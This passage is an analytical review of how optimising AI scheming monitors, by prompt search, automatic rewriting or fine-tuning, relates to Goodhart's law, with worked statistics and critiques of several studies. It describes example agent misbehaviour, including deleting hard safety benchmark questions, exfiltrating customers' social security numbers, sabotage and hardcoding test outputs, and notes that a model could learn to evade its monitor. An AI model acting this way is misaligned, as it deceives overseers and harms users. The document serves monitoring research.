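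The luck in the opening example is a case of the regressional variant. A high training score comes partly from real quality and partly from error, so choosing a monitor for its score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches options unlike those on which the relationship between proxy and target was observed. Among ordinary prompts, a higher training score may go with better detection. Further optimisation may produce a prompt with 60 rules, each written to fix one mistake on a training trajectory. At that point, a further rise in the score no longer indicates better detection. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this variant, one in which the developer's understanding of the relationship was too simple all along and one in which the relationship itself changes beyond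 some point.

The causal variant arises when a developer intervenes on something that correlates with good detection but doesn't cause it. Suppose capable models both detect more misbehaviour and write longer explanations. Instructing a weak monitor to write longer explanations would make its output resemble theirs without improving its verdicts. A cruder example is deleting ambiguous trajectories from the evaluation set, which raises the score without changing the monitor.

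In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals causes the breakdown. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that a model trained against a monitor could learn to evade it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions the first category, suggesting that the regressional variant may just be the irreducible error of an imperfect proxy, whereas Goodhart's law implies that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. The arithmetic partly supports this objection, because regressional error alone makes a score too high but never makes further optimisation harmful.

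### How much of a high score is real

Let *M* be a monitor's measured accuracy, *G* its true accuracy and *Z* the error, so that *M* = *G* + *Z*. Suppose that *G* and *Z* are independent and normal across the candidate monitors, and that *Z* averages zero. The best prediction of *G* from *M* is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *G* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. The covariance of *G* with *G* + *Z* is simply the variance of *G*, so:

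E[*G* | *M* = *m*] − mean(*G*) = (*m* − mean(*M*)) × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*Z*))

Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The fraction is then 0.0009/0.0013, or 0.69. A prompt that scores 0.87 is 0.07 above average, and on average about 0.048 of that lead is real, so its expected true accuracy is 0.848. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.01, the fraction would be 0.2 and the expected true accuracy for the same score would be 0.814. In the opening example, the prompts all had the same true accuracy, so the fraction was zero and the winner's whole lead was luck.

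*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. A developer can estimate the variance of the errors by bootstrapping and subtract it from the variance of the scores to get the variance of the true accuracies. But the correction works only for data of the same kind, and only if the errors behave as assumed.

Under these assumptions, expected true accuracy rises with the score. The gap between the two widens, but the prompt with the highest score is still the best choice.

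### When more optimisation does harm

That conclusion depends on the errors being normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studied the same sum of target and error with other distributions. Normal errors produced only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and more common than equally large target values, the proxy and the target become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

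In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the target. With normal distributions, and a target that varies more than the error, this changes the fraction in the formula above but not the outcome. They call this case benign because the target keeps rising even though the correlation between proxy and target among the selected options shrinks towards zero. They also construct a case in which the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to accompany low values of the target, so the expected target falls towards its minimum as the threshold on the proxy rises. With one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the expected target to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises this line of research as showing that optimisation stays useful if the target has the heavier tail, and becomes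 useless and then harmful as the tail of the error grows heavier.

Measured accuracy can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it never exceeds 1, and the sampling error of an average over hundreds of trajectories is close to normal. A similar effect can still occur if a few candidate monitors get high training scores in a different way from the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary monitors, distributed as in the example with an average accuracy of 0.80, and one that has memorised the training labels. It has a training accuracy of 1 and a real accuracy of 0.50. The developer draws some of these monitors at random and keeps the one with the best training score.

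| Monitors compared | Winner's average training accuracy | Winner's average real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.826 |
| 1,001 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Training accuracy rises throughout. Real accuracy rises at first because the developer is choosing among ordinary monitors, then falls because the draw is increasingly likely to include the memoriser, which is always selected when present. Testing the selected monitor on fresh data would immediately reveal the problem.

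Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a similar but more abstract result. If a proxy carries only a limited amount of information about the true objective, a sufficiently capable optimiser does worse by pursuing the proxy than by ignoring it. But for any positive amount of information, some proxy exists that improves on the starting point if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a useful middle range of optimisation can exist, but a developer with a particular proxy would still have to find that range by testing.

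### A shortcut worked through

A shortcut can cause a large gap without bad luck or memorisation. Suppose that, because of how the data were made, a particular phrase appears in the agent's closing message in 95% of the bad training transcripts and 5% of the benign ones. A monitor that flags only the transcripts containing the phrase is right 95% of the time in training. It is also right 95% of the time on fresh transcripts from the same source, so the usual check for overfitting doesn't reveal the shortcut.

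On a new source, the phrase might appear in the same fraction *q* of bad and benign transcripts. The monitor would then correctly classify a fraction *q* of the bad transcripts and 1 − *q* of the benign ones, so its accuracy on a balanced set would be 50% whatever *q* is.

A monitor that can also use a genuine sign of misbehaviour may do no better. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of bad transcripts and 20% of benign ones on every source, independently of the phrase. A monitor using only the sign would be 80% accurate on every source. In training, however, the phrase's presence multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 19 (0.95/0.05), while the sign's presence multiplies them by only 4 (0.80/0.20). Their absence divides the odds by 19 and 4 respectively. The phrase therefore outweighs the sign whenever they conflict, so the monitor with the best possible training accuracy always follows the phrase.

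In that case, training has raised accuracy from 80% to 95% on the old source and lowered it from 80% to 50% on the new one. The monitor's ranking of transcripts worsens less than its verdicts, because the sign still shifts the scores a little. If the phrase appears in half of all the new transcripts, the AUROC is 0.65, compared with 0.80 for the sign alone. If the phrase never appears in them, the monitor flags nothing at its old threshold, but its AUROC is still 0.80 and a lower threshold would restore its accuracy to 80%.

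The optimisation method affects how likely a monitor is to pick up the shortcut. A developer who compares five general-purpose prompts may never try one that mentions the phrase. Fine-tuning is presumably more likely to find the shortcut, because it adjusts the weights towards any feature that reduces the loss. Less capable models may also rely more on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, when language models were trained on people's preferences, smaller models and those kept closer to their starting point extrapolated more strongly on features such as length.

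### Overoptimised reward models

The best-known measurements of a proxy failing under optimisation come from chatbot training. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Developers then optimise a second model, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far.

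Gao and colleagues needed so many measurements that human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10% of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labelled pairs. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

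They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change. In both cases they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

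best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The coefficients *α* and *β* depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, or *n* is about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

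Of the four variants, they use regressional error to explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't explain why the gold score then falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, because as the policy changes, it writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length improves an answer.

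Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

Later work by Aouad and colleagues refined the role of data, using a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation *σ*. They proved that the real gain from optimisation can't exceed *σ*√(2*K*), where *K* is the KL divergence. For best-of-1,000, this limit is about 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 expected for the largest of 1,000 normal draws. They trace the dependence on *K* to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis, which explains the resemblance to picking the luckiest prompt. They also proved a second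 limit, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, three sizes of proxy and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right. A straight line explained only 57.1%. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when noise reversed a third of the labels. The theory treats each answer's quality as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset. This limits how well the theory applies to monitors, because real models do generalise to some extent, and a held-out test measures how much.

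### How far the analogy reaches

A monitor trains on a fixed set of transcripts, whereas a policy produces the text that the reward model scores, so optimisation moves the policy towards text where the reward model is unreliable. A monitor's reward also usually comes from comparing its verdict with a label, which leaves no learned score to exploit. The mechanism that Gao and colleagues blame for the fall in the gold score is therefore largely absent from monitor training, and there is no particular reason to expect their curves to fit a monitor's held-out score.

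Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample, and this description also applies to monitors. The closest counterpart to a monitor in their experiment is the reward model, since it also reads text and learns to reproduce labels. They found that new data helped but repeated passes over the same data didn't, which is probably more relevant to monitors than the shape of the curves.

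Evidence on direct alignment algorithms makes the two cases look somewhat more alike. These methods fit a policy directly to people's preferences without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that answer quality, as judged by GPT-4 against human-written answers, follows the same curve as in reinforcement learning, rising and then falling. So a model can overoptimise even when it learns from labels alone. However, the policy writes its own answers and can move away from those in its training data, whereas a monitor that outputs a verdict has little room to do so.

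The analogy is also stronger when another model supplies the monitor's reward, for instance by grading its written reasoning. The monitor can then produce reasoning unlike anything the grader was built to assess, just as a policy can with a reward model. If the monitor is rewarded only for a correct verdict on a fixed transcript, its held-out score is more likely to level off, or to fall because the monitor has memorised training examples or learned a shortcut.

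### Rival explanations

Optimisation may not be the cause of a gap between training and held-out scores. The held-out data may be harder, its labels may be wrong, its transcripts may lack the decisive information, or the underlying model may be too weak. At least in simple cases, these causes produce different patterns as optimisation increases.

| Cause of the gap | Training score | Fresh data, same kind | New source |
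|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | keeps rising | levels off or falls | levels off or falls |
| Shortcut | rises | rises | levels off or falls, possibly below the untrained monitor |
| Harder test data | rises | rises | rises from a lower start, perhaps more slowly |
| Random errors in the test labels | rises | rises | rises to a ceiling below 1 |
| Information missing from the new transcripts | rises | rises | levels off for every monitor |
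| Weak base model | levels off early on difficult cases | levels off early | levels off early; a stronger model does better |

The case for harder test data is strongest if recognising misbehaviour is intrinsically harder to transfer than other skills. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about agents in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that ignored safety, in experiments with a mathematical control problem, a simulated drone and a language model working with customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

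For the control problem, Slutzky and colleagues proved that, in many cases, a slight change in the task can change the best safe behaviour more sharply than the best unsafe behaviour. Monitoring seems to have the same property. For example, creating an administrator account is sabotage if the engineer asked only for a storage bucket, but correct if the request included the account. Because changing a few words in the request can reverse the right verdict, a monitor needs many examples to learn the boundary between sabotage and correct behaviour. The study didn't test monitors, but if its explanation carries over, both scores could rise during training, with the training score rising faster than the score on a new source. The gap would then widen without any overfitting or shortcut.

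Wrong test labels lower even a perfect monitor's score. If 5% of the training labels are wrong at random, a monitor can score above 95% in training only by reproducing some of the errors, which is a sign of memorisation. If the training and test labels share systematic errors, the measured score can rise during training while the real accuracy falls. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own experiment, which can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Checking by hand a sample of the cases where the monitor and the labels disagree would help to distinguish the monitor's errors from the labeller's.

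Missing information limits a monitor's accuracy, however well the monitor is optimised. If a fifth of the transcripts come in identical pairs, one bad and one benign, the best possible accuracy is 90%. This limit produces a gap between training and held-out scores only if the training transcripts are more informative than the new ones, which is quite plausible if a checker has screened the training data, as in the Gloom pipeline. A real agent may take the decisive action in a file that the transcript doesn't show. If this explanation is right, different monitors and careful human readers will fail on the same transcripts, and adding the missing file will help all of them.

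A weak base model is the simplest explanation, and it may be the most common. If the model can't follow a 20,000-token session, changing the prompt's wording won't enable it to, and training may raise the score mainly through superficial features that the model can detect. If this explanation is right, using the same prompt or training data with a stronger model should raise the score on the new source more than further optimisation does. The difference should be largest on long or technical transcripts.

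Several of these causes predict that the held-out score will stop rising, so a plateau like the one Storf and colleagues found when optimising prompts doesn't identify the cause. A fall below the untrained monitor's score is more informative. Harder data, random label errors and missing information can all keep a score low, but they don't explain why it would drop as training continues. Learning a shortcut or memorising examples would explain a drop, but only memorisation should also lower the score on fresh data of the same kind as the training data.

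## Experiments that optimise a monitor's prompt

Storf and colleagues optimised monitors only on synthetic trajectories and tested them on agents working in real computer environments. They also increased the amount of optimisation in stages, which shows whether the test score rises with the training score. Their training score corresponds to *T* and their test score to *N*, though the training and test data differ considerably.

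### Two sources of synthetic trajectories

Both of their pipelines, STRIDE and Gloom, start from a written definition of scheming. Each pipeline supplied 1,000 trajectories, half of them bad.

STRIDE builds each trajectory from a scenario, which combines one of 77 settings, one of 376 user tasks and, for bad trajectories, one of 73 secret goals. Many settings resemble current uses of AI agents, such as research engineering, but some are far-fetched, such as the operating system of a brain implant. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the trajectory and Claude Sonnet 4 rates its realism. If the rating is below 7 out of 10, Gemini rewrites the trajectory using Claude's comments, and most pass after three or four attempts. For bad trajectories, Gemini also lists the messages that contain the misbehaviour. Claude checks the trajectory against this list, and only those with perfect marks enter the dataset.

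In one example, a user asks the agent to compare two models on several benchmarks, including one for safety. The agent deletes the harder versions of 58 duplicated safety questions, which makes both models look safer than they are.

Gloom generates each trajectory turn by turn, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The model first expands the definition of scheming, then writes tasks and several behaviours for each, some misaligned and some benign. One copy of the model acts as the agent while another simulates the output of each command, usually for at most 15 to 20 turns. A third copy, which is given the intended behaviour, scores the transcript on 26 criteria. The main filter is whether the agent did what its instructions called for. In one misaligned trajectory, an agent speeds up a financial firm's database as requested but also sends customers' social security numbers to an outside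 server.

Because the same task can appear with both good and bad behaviour, a monitor can't do well on Gloom just by recognising the task.

### The test environments

The test trajectories come from ControlArena, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute for running agents in working environments. Storf and colleagues collected 1,500 trajectories in each of five:

- AgentDojo, where the agent is a digital assistant with access to email, calendars and banking
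- BashBench, where it works on a Linux command line
- Infrastructure-as-Code, where it edits cloud configurations
- RogueEval, where it edits code that controls how it runs or how people evaluate it
- SHADE Arena, where it carries out long office tasks across several online services

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of the trajectories in every environment.

### From fifteen prompts to automatic rewriting

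In the lightest form of optimisation, the researchers searched over 45 combinations of 15 prompts and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) separately on each synthetic dataset. They intended the three prompts they wrote themselves as a lower bound.

The next level was refinement by hand, which they stopped after three rounds because further changes were doing more harm than good.

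The heaviest level of optimisation used two automatic optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a second language model diagnose the monitor's failures and rewrite the prompt, and it keeps a pool of prompts that no other prompt beats on every example. MIPROv2 generates candidate instructions and worked examples, then uses the results so far to decide which combination to try next. Each optimiser ran separately from each of three starting prompts: a one-sentence baseline, the best prompt in the search and the best hand-refined prompt. All runs used the software's "light" budget, so even the heaviest optimisation in the study was fairly modest.

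### How much of the gain carried over

The search produced monitors with a test pAUROC of 0.853 when Storf and colleagues used Gloom for selection and 0.866 when they used STRIDE. This means the monitors caught about 85 to 87% of bad trajectories, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. Random guessing would catch 10%.

An appendix gives test scores for individual prompts, which the researchers recommend using with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

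| Prompt | Test pAUROC |
|---|---|
| One-sentence baseline | 0.735 |
| Best of the 15 on Gloom | 0.863 |
| Best of the 15 on STRIDE | 0.889 |
| Baseline refined by hand on Gloom | 0.895 |

The two search winners score slightly higher here than in the main text. The STRIDE results in the main text may come from a different monitor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that wouldn't explain the difference for Gloom.

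In both sets of figures, choosing a prompt on synthetic data clearly improved scores on realistic data, by 0.13 to 0.15 in the table. On STRIDE, the worst, median and best prompts in training ranked in the same order on the test set. On Gloom, the best prompt scored slightly below the median one on the test set, although the error bars overlapped. Synthetic data may therefore be good enough to reject bad prompts but not to rank the good ones. One of the three prompts intended as a lower bound scored best in the search on STRIDE, which suggests that elaborate prompts had no great advantage.

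Compared with the search, heavier optimisation either made no significant difference or lowered the test score, except that refinement by hand on STRIDE produced a significant gain. Storf and colleagues treat this gain as an isolated result, but also as some evidence that STRIDE allows more optimisation than Gloom before overfitting begins. It could also be chance, since six independent comparisons with no real differences would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time.

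The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim that performance had saturated. A prompt refined by hand on Gloom, starting from the one-sentence baseline, scored 0.895, compared with 0.863 for the prompt the search selected on the same data. The researchers report the hand-refined prompt as their highest scorer on the test set, so selection probably inflates its score a little. Even so, the results suggest that several methods end up between about 0.85 and 0.90, more than they suggest that a simple search can't be beaten.

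### Did heavier optimisation overfit?

Storf and colleagues conclude that monitors readily overfit once optimisation goes beyond the initial search. To support this, the training score should rise while the test score stays flat or falls, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the training score rose. According to the main text, training scores did not improve significantly when refinement started from the best prompts in the search, but according to a figure caption for refinement by hand on Gloom, training performance improved and test performance didn't. Both could be true if the rise in training was small. But if the training score hardly moved, the extra optimisation failed, and a lower test score would be a side effect of changing a prompt that already worked.

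These side effects are easy to produce because a prompt applies to every transcript. Suppose a monitor misses an agent that disabled some logging, so the developer adds a rule that changes to logging are suspicious. The monitor now catches that agent, but it also gives higher scores to agents doing honest maintenance. In the study, fixing particular failures by hand introduced new ones elsewhere. The researchers also judged from reading the results that optimisation increasingly exploited quirks of the synthetic data, though this is a qualitative impression rather than a measurement.

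As an example of such quirks, one prompt that GEPA produced contains separate rules for particular scenarios, including a list for recruitment that counts recommending human review of borderline cases as good behaviour. The rule is sensible, but none of the five test environments is built around recruitment. *TextReg* (2026), which studies prompt optimisation in general, associates overfitting with this kind of growth, in which prompts get longer and accumulate narrow instructions drawn from individual examples.

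*TextReg* defines "prompt distributional overfitting" as a fall in training loss while the gap between training loss and loss on a shifted dataset widens. The optimised prompt may still do well on fresh examples from the original source, so an ordinary validation set wouldn't reveal the problem. The definition is rather broad because it also covers prompts that improve on both datasets but improve more on the training data.

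The automatic optimisers also had a handicap unrelated to overfitting, because they worked from right-or-wrong verdicts at a cut-off of 5 instead of pAUROC. The two measures can prefer different prompts. Take ten bad and ten benign trajectories and two prompts, with invented scores:

| | Bad trajectories | Benign trajectories | Correct at a cut-off of 5 | pAUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | ten score 7 | nine score 2, one scores 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
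| Prompt Q | eight score 9, two score 4 | ten score 2 | 90% | 1 |

Prompt Q ranks every bad trajectory above every benign one, and lowering its threshold to 4 would remove all its errors. An optimiser given only the verdicts at a threshold of 5 will still keep prompt P. So when GEPA or MIPROv2 lowered the test pAUROC, the cause may have been the wrong objective. Manual refinement used pAUROC throughout, so its failure to improve on the best Gloom prompt is better evidence of a real limit.

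Evidence from other tasks on whether prompts overfit is mixed. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examined methods in which a model's written criticism of a prompt guides each revision. It found no sign of overfitting in five trials per dataset, each with ten passes over only 30 training examples. The score on those examples was about the same after ten passes as after one. The optimiser also failed to learn training labels that were consistently wrong.

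That result makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a gap produced by this sort of optimiser, since a prompt that can't learn 30 wrong answers has little capacity to memorise right ones. The gap could still arise because the prompt suits synthetic scenarios better than real ones. The result also fits the main text of Storf and colleagues, which reports that further refinement didn't raise the training score much.

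*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of small datasets, where it describes overfitting as prevalent. It presents generalisation bounds that use more informative priors, which are weights assigned to prompts before seeing the data. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 1,000 trajectories, a bound that treats all possible prompts equally has a margin of about 0.76. Weighting prompts by their probability under a language model reduces the margin to 0.34 if the model gives the prompt's tokens an average probability of one in ten. That margin is still too wide to certify a monitor, but the reduction helps explain why sensible prompts overfit less than a count of all possible prompts would imply.

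### Is the synthetic data to blame?

If the synthetic trajectories are too artificial, a monitor optimised on realistic ones should do better. Storf and colleagues tested this with 1,000 ControlArena trajectories that they kept out of the test set. They searched over prompts and models, then did one round of refinement by hand, and the resulting monitor had a test pAUROC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83). The monitors optimised on synthetic data had done at least as well, so the difference between synthetic and realistic data can't fully explain the plateau.

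But 0.81 is a poor estimate of the best possible score, because other monitors in the study scored higher on the test set. If this search covered the original 45 combinations, at least one that it didn't select would have scored 0.85 or more. A likely reason is that the 1,000 trajectories came from only some of the five environments. The search would then have chosen a monitor that suited those environments, and part of the distribution shift would have remained. The round of refinement may also have lowered the score. A more convincing control would use trajectories from all five environments, with separate tasks for optimisation and testing, and as much optimisation as was done with the synthetic data.

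The trajectories in STRIDE and Gloom differ a good deal, yet performance plateaued at about the same level with both, which is further evidence against blaming one flawed dataset. The two could still share weaknesses, because they use the same definition of scheming and both rely on language models to generate examples of it.

### The Kimi K2.6 pilot

Another possible cause is that changing a monitor's prompt improves it less than changing the model's weights would. Storf and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the frontier models they had used as monitors, because the companies' fine-tuning services reject training data about scheming. They instead used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to compare four methods on the same 2,000 synthetic trajectories. The prompt search raised the model's test pAUROC by 0.19 over the untuned monitor. The other three methods, which were refinement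 by hand, GEPA and supervised fine-tuning, did not do significantly better than the prompt search.

The results for each environment are more informative than the overall score.

| Environment | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Refined by hand | GEPA | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
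| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| SHADE Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

Almost all of the gain came from AgentDojo, RogueEval and SHADE Arena. On BashBench, the untuned monitor was already close to perfect. After the search, the monitor was close to perfect on AgentDojo too, so most of the remaining errors were in RogueEval and SHADE Arena.

In those two environments, the later methods differ more than they do overall. Compared with the best of the 15 prompts, GEPA lost 0.094 on RogueEval and gained 0.049 on SHADE Arena, while refinement by hand had the opposite effects, both smaller. Storf and colleagues regard the four optimised monitors as essentially tied, with some spread in the noisier environments. But RogueEval has about 1,500 trajectories, so a difference of 0.094 is probably too large to be noise. It seems more likely that the overall score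 stayed flat because gains in one environment cancelled losses in another, as would happen if prompt changes had side effects.

The plateau may have a cause more specific to RogueEval and SHADE Arena, such as missing information, unfamiliar technical content or long transcripts. The researchers suggest that it reflects a broad limitation of monitors that see only an agent's actions, but it isn't clear why such a limitation wouldn't also affect BashBench and AgentDojo. Results for each environment from the frontier monitors would help to settle this, since Kimi may have weaknesses that they don't share.

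The pilot's absolute scores can't be compared with those of the frontier monitors. The 24,000-token limit removed 45% of the SHADE Arena trajectories but at most about 5% in any other environment. Long transcripts are probably harder, so the filter makes Kimi's overall score look better. The filter doesn't affect the comparison between methods, because all of them used the same filtered set.

### What happened during fine-tuning

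The fine-tuning runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and keeps the original ones unchanged. Storf and colleagues made two passes over the training data, 124 steps in all, and tried five learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights. They tracked pAUROC on about 580 fresh synthetic trajectories.

At the two highest learning rates, the training loss fell by orders of magnitude, but pAUROC on the fresh trajectories peaked within about 20 steps and then dropped sharply. The monitor had learned to give mostly the two target scores, 1 and 10, which made up about 87% of its scores by step 80 at the highest rate. It gave few of the intermediate scores that rank uncertain cases, much like a monitor that answers only yes or no.

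Distribution shift can't explain this drop, because the fresh trajectories came from the same pipelines as the training data. The training loss rewarded confident scores of 1 and 10, whereas pAUROC measures how well the monitor ranks trajectories. Some memorisation may also have contributed. Softer targets or a loss closer to pAUROC might avoid the problem, but the pilot didn't test either.

A much lower learning rate worked better, raising pAUROC on the fresh synthetic trajectories from 0.866 to 0.897 by step 20, roughly a third of the way through the first pass. On ControlArena, the fine-tuned monitor scored 0.907 (interval 0.897 to 0.916), almost the same as the best prompt, whose interval was 0.897 to 0.917. Training the monitor on the score alone, without any reasoning before it, gave 0.903.

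The pilot shows that two simple fine-tuning recipes didn't beat a good prompt for one model. Storf and colleagues call this result a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve, since they tried only one LoRA configuration and a few learning rates.

The study also leaves open whether the underlying models were too weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 performed about equally well with basic prompts, but they are of roughly similar ability, so this doesn't show that the choice of model matters little. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro out of the main experiments because of their cost. All five models date from 2025. Running the 15 prompts with a substantially stronger model would be a cheap way to find out whether performance plateaus at a different level.

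### What the test set leaves out

Agents that scheme in ControlArena have been instructed to sabotage. An agent that developed a harmful goal through training might act at different times or cause different kinds of harm, so a monitor's good score on instructed sabotage is only indirect evidence about the behaviour that worries developers most. The secret tasks are also deliberately severe, so they exclude milder misconduct.

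Dropping the 49% of sabotage runs that failed narrows the test further. The remaining runs probably overrepresent secret tasks that agents find easy. Nobody knows how well the monitors detect failed attempts, which a developer would also want to know about. If a monitor caught 90% of successful attempts but only 60% of failed ones, and half of all attempts failed, it would catch 75% overall. The synthetic pipelines also keep only trajectories in which the misbehaviour succeeds, so comparing training and test scores doesn't reveal this difference from real use.

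Storf and colleagues label a run benign if the agent received no secret task. If an agent cheated on its own during such a run, a monitor that correctly flagged the cheating would be marked as raising a false alarm.

Only half of the test trajectories are benign, which leaves 3,750 for measuring the low false alarm rates that matter when misbehaviour is rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a monitor would raise about four false alarms, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

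### A prototype tested on another kind of misbehaviour

Before using the test set, Storf and colleagues checked that every secret task fitted the definition of scheming used for the training data. Their results therefore show transfer to new environments but not to a new kind of misbehaviour. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* describes an earlier prototype that was tested on a new kind of misbehaviour. Its developers searched over prompts and models using sabotage trajectories from ControlArena, and wrote new prompts by combining successful parts of earlier ones. They then tested the best monitor on reward hacking in SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks.

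The monitor's AUROC was 99.3% in training and 93.9% on the test, a gap of 5.4 points. The first prompt, before any tuning, had already scored 93.5% on the same test, so tuning added only 0.4 points. Both test scores may be somewhat too high, because language models helped correct the labels and may make the same mistakes as the monitor. Unlike the monitors in the later study, this one could also read the agent's reasoning when it was available.

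How tuning affected the gap depends on the first prompt's training score, which the developers don't give. If that score was 98.9%, the gap was already 5.4 points before tuning and came entirely from the change of data. If it was 95%, tuning raised the score on sabotage by 4.3 points, but raised the score on reward hacking by less than a tenth as much.

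## Experiments that fine-tune a monitor on labelled examples

Fine-tuning lets a developer adjust far more than a prompt does, so the monitor can learn more but can also fit the training data more closely. In the Kimi K2.6 pilot, fine-tuning did no better than a well-chosen prompt, but it used only 2,000 synthetic trajectories. Three larger studies fine-tuned open-weight models on one kind of labelled example and tested them on another, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports that the gains are mostly confined to the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. Martin and Roger trained on a neighbouring task and got most of the gain that came from training directly on the target task. Quan and colleagues found improvements on five of the six datasets they had left out of training.

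### Unsafe code and gamed tests

The test set in *AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 3,010 responses, half of them bad. Some of the bad responses are harmful answers or insecure code. Others are sycophantic, meaning that a hint such as a user's confident but wrong opinion led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. The rest are cases of specification gaming, in which the model exploits a flaw in how its work is evaluated, for example by hardcoding a test's expected outputs.

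The developers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to detect whether a response contains misbehaviour. The training data included 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy, only some of which had matching benign responses, and no examples of specification gaming. The developers trained one monitor on all the data and five others on one subset each. A monitor's score on the kind of misbehaviour it was trained on therefore corresponds to *F*, the score on fresh data of the same kind, and its score on specification gaming corresponds to *N*.

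| Training data | Unsafe code: miss rate | Unsafe code: false alarm rate | Gaming in code: miss rate | Gaming in code: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Unsafe code | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Everything | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The developers interpret the last two miss rates for gaming as negative transfer and a failure to generalise, but the false alarm rates fell at the same time. A monitor with a higher threshold for flagging will miss more bad responses, even if it distinguishes them from benign ones as well as before.

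A rough way to allow for this is to subtract both error rates from 1, which gives 0 for a monitor that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. For gaming in code, the result is 0.16 for the untrained monitor, 0.23 after training on everything and 0.08 after training on unsafe code. So training on everything seems to have made the monitor slightly better at separating gaming from honest work, although its miss rate rose by 21 percentage points.

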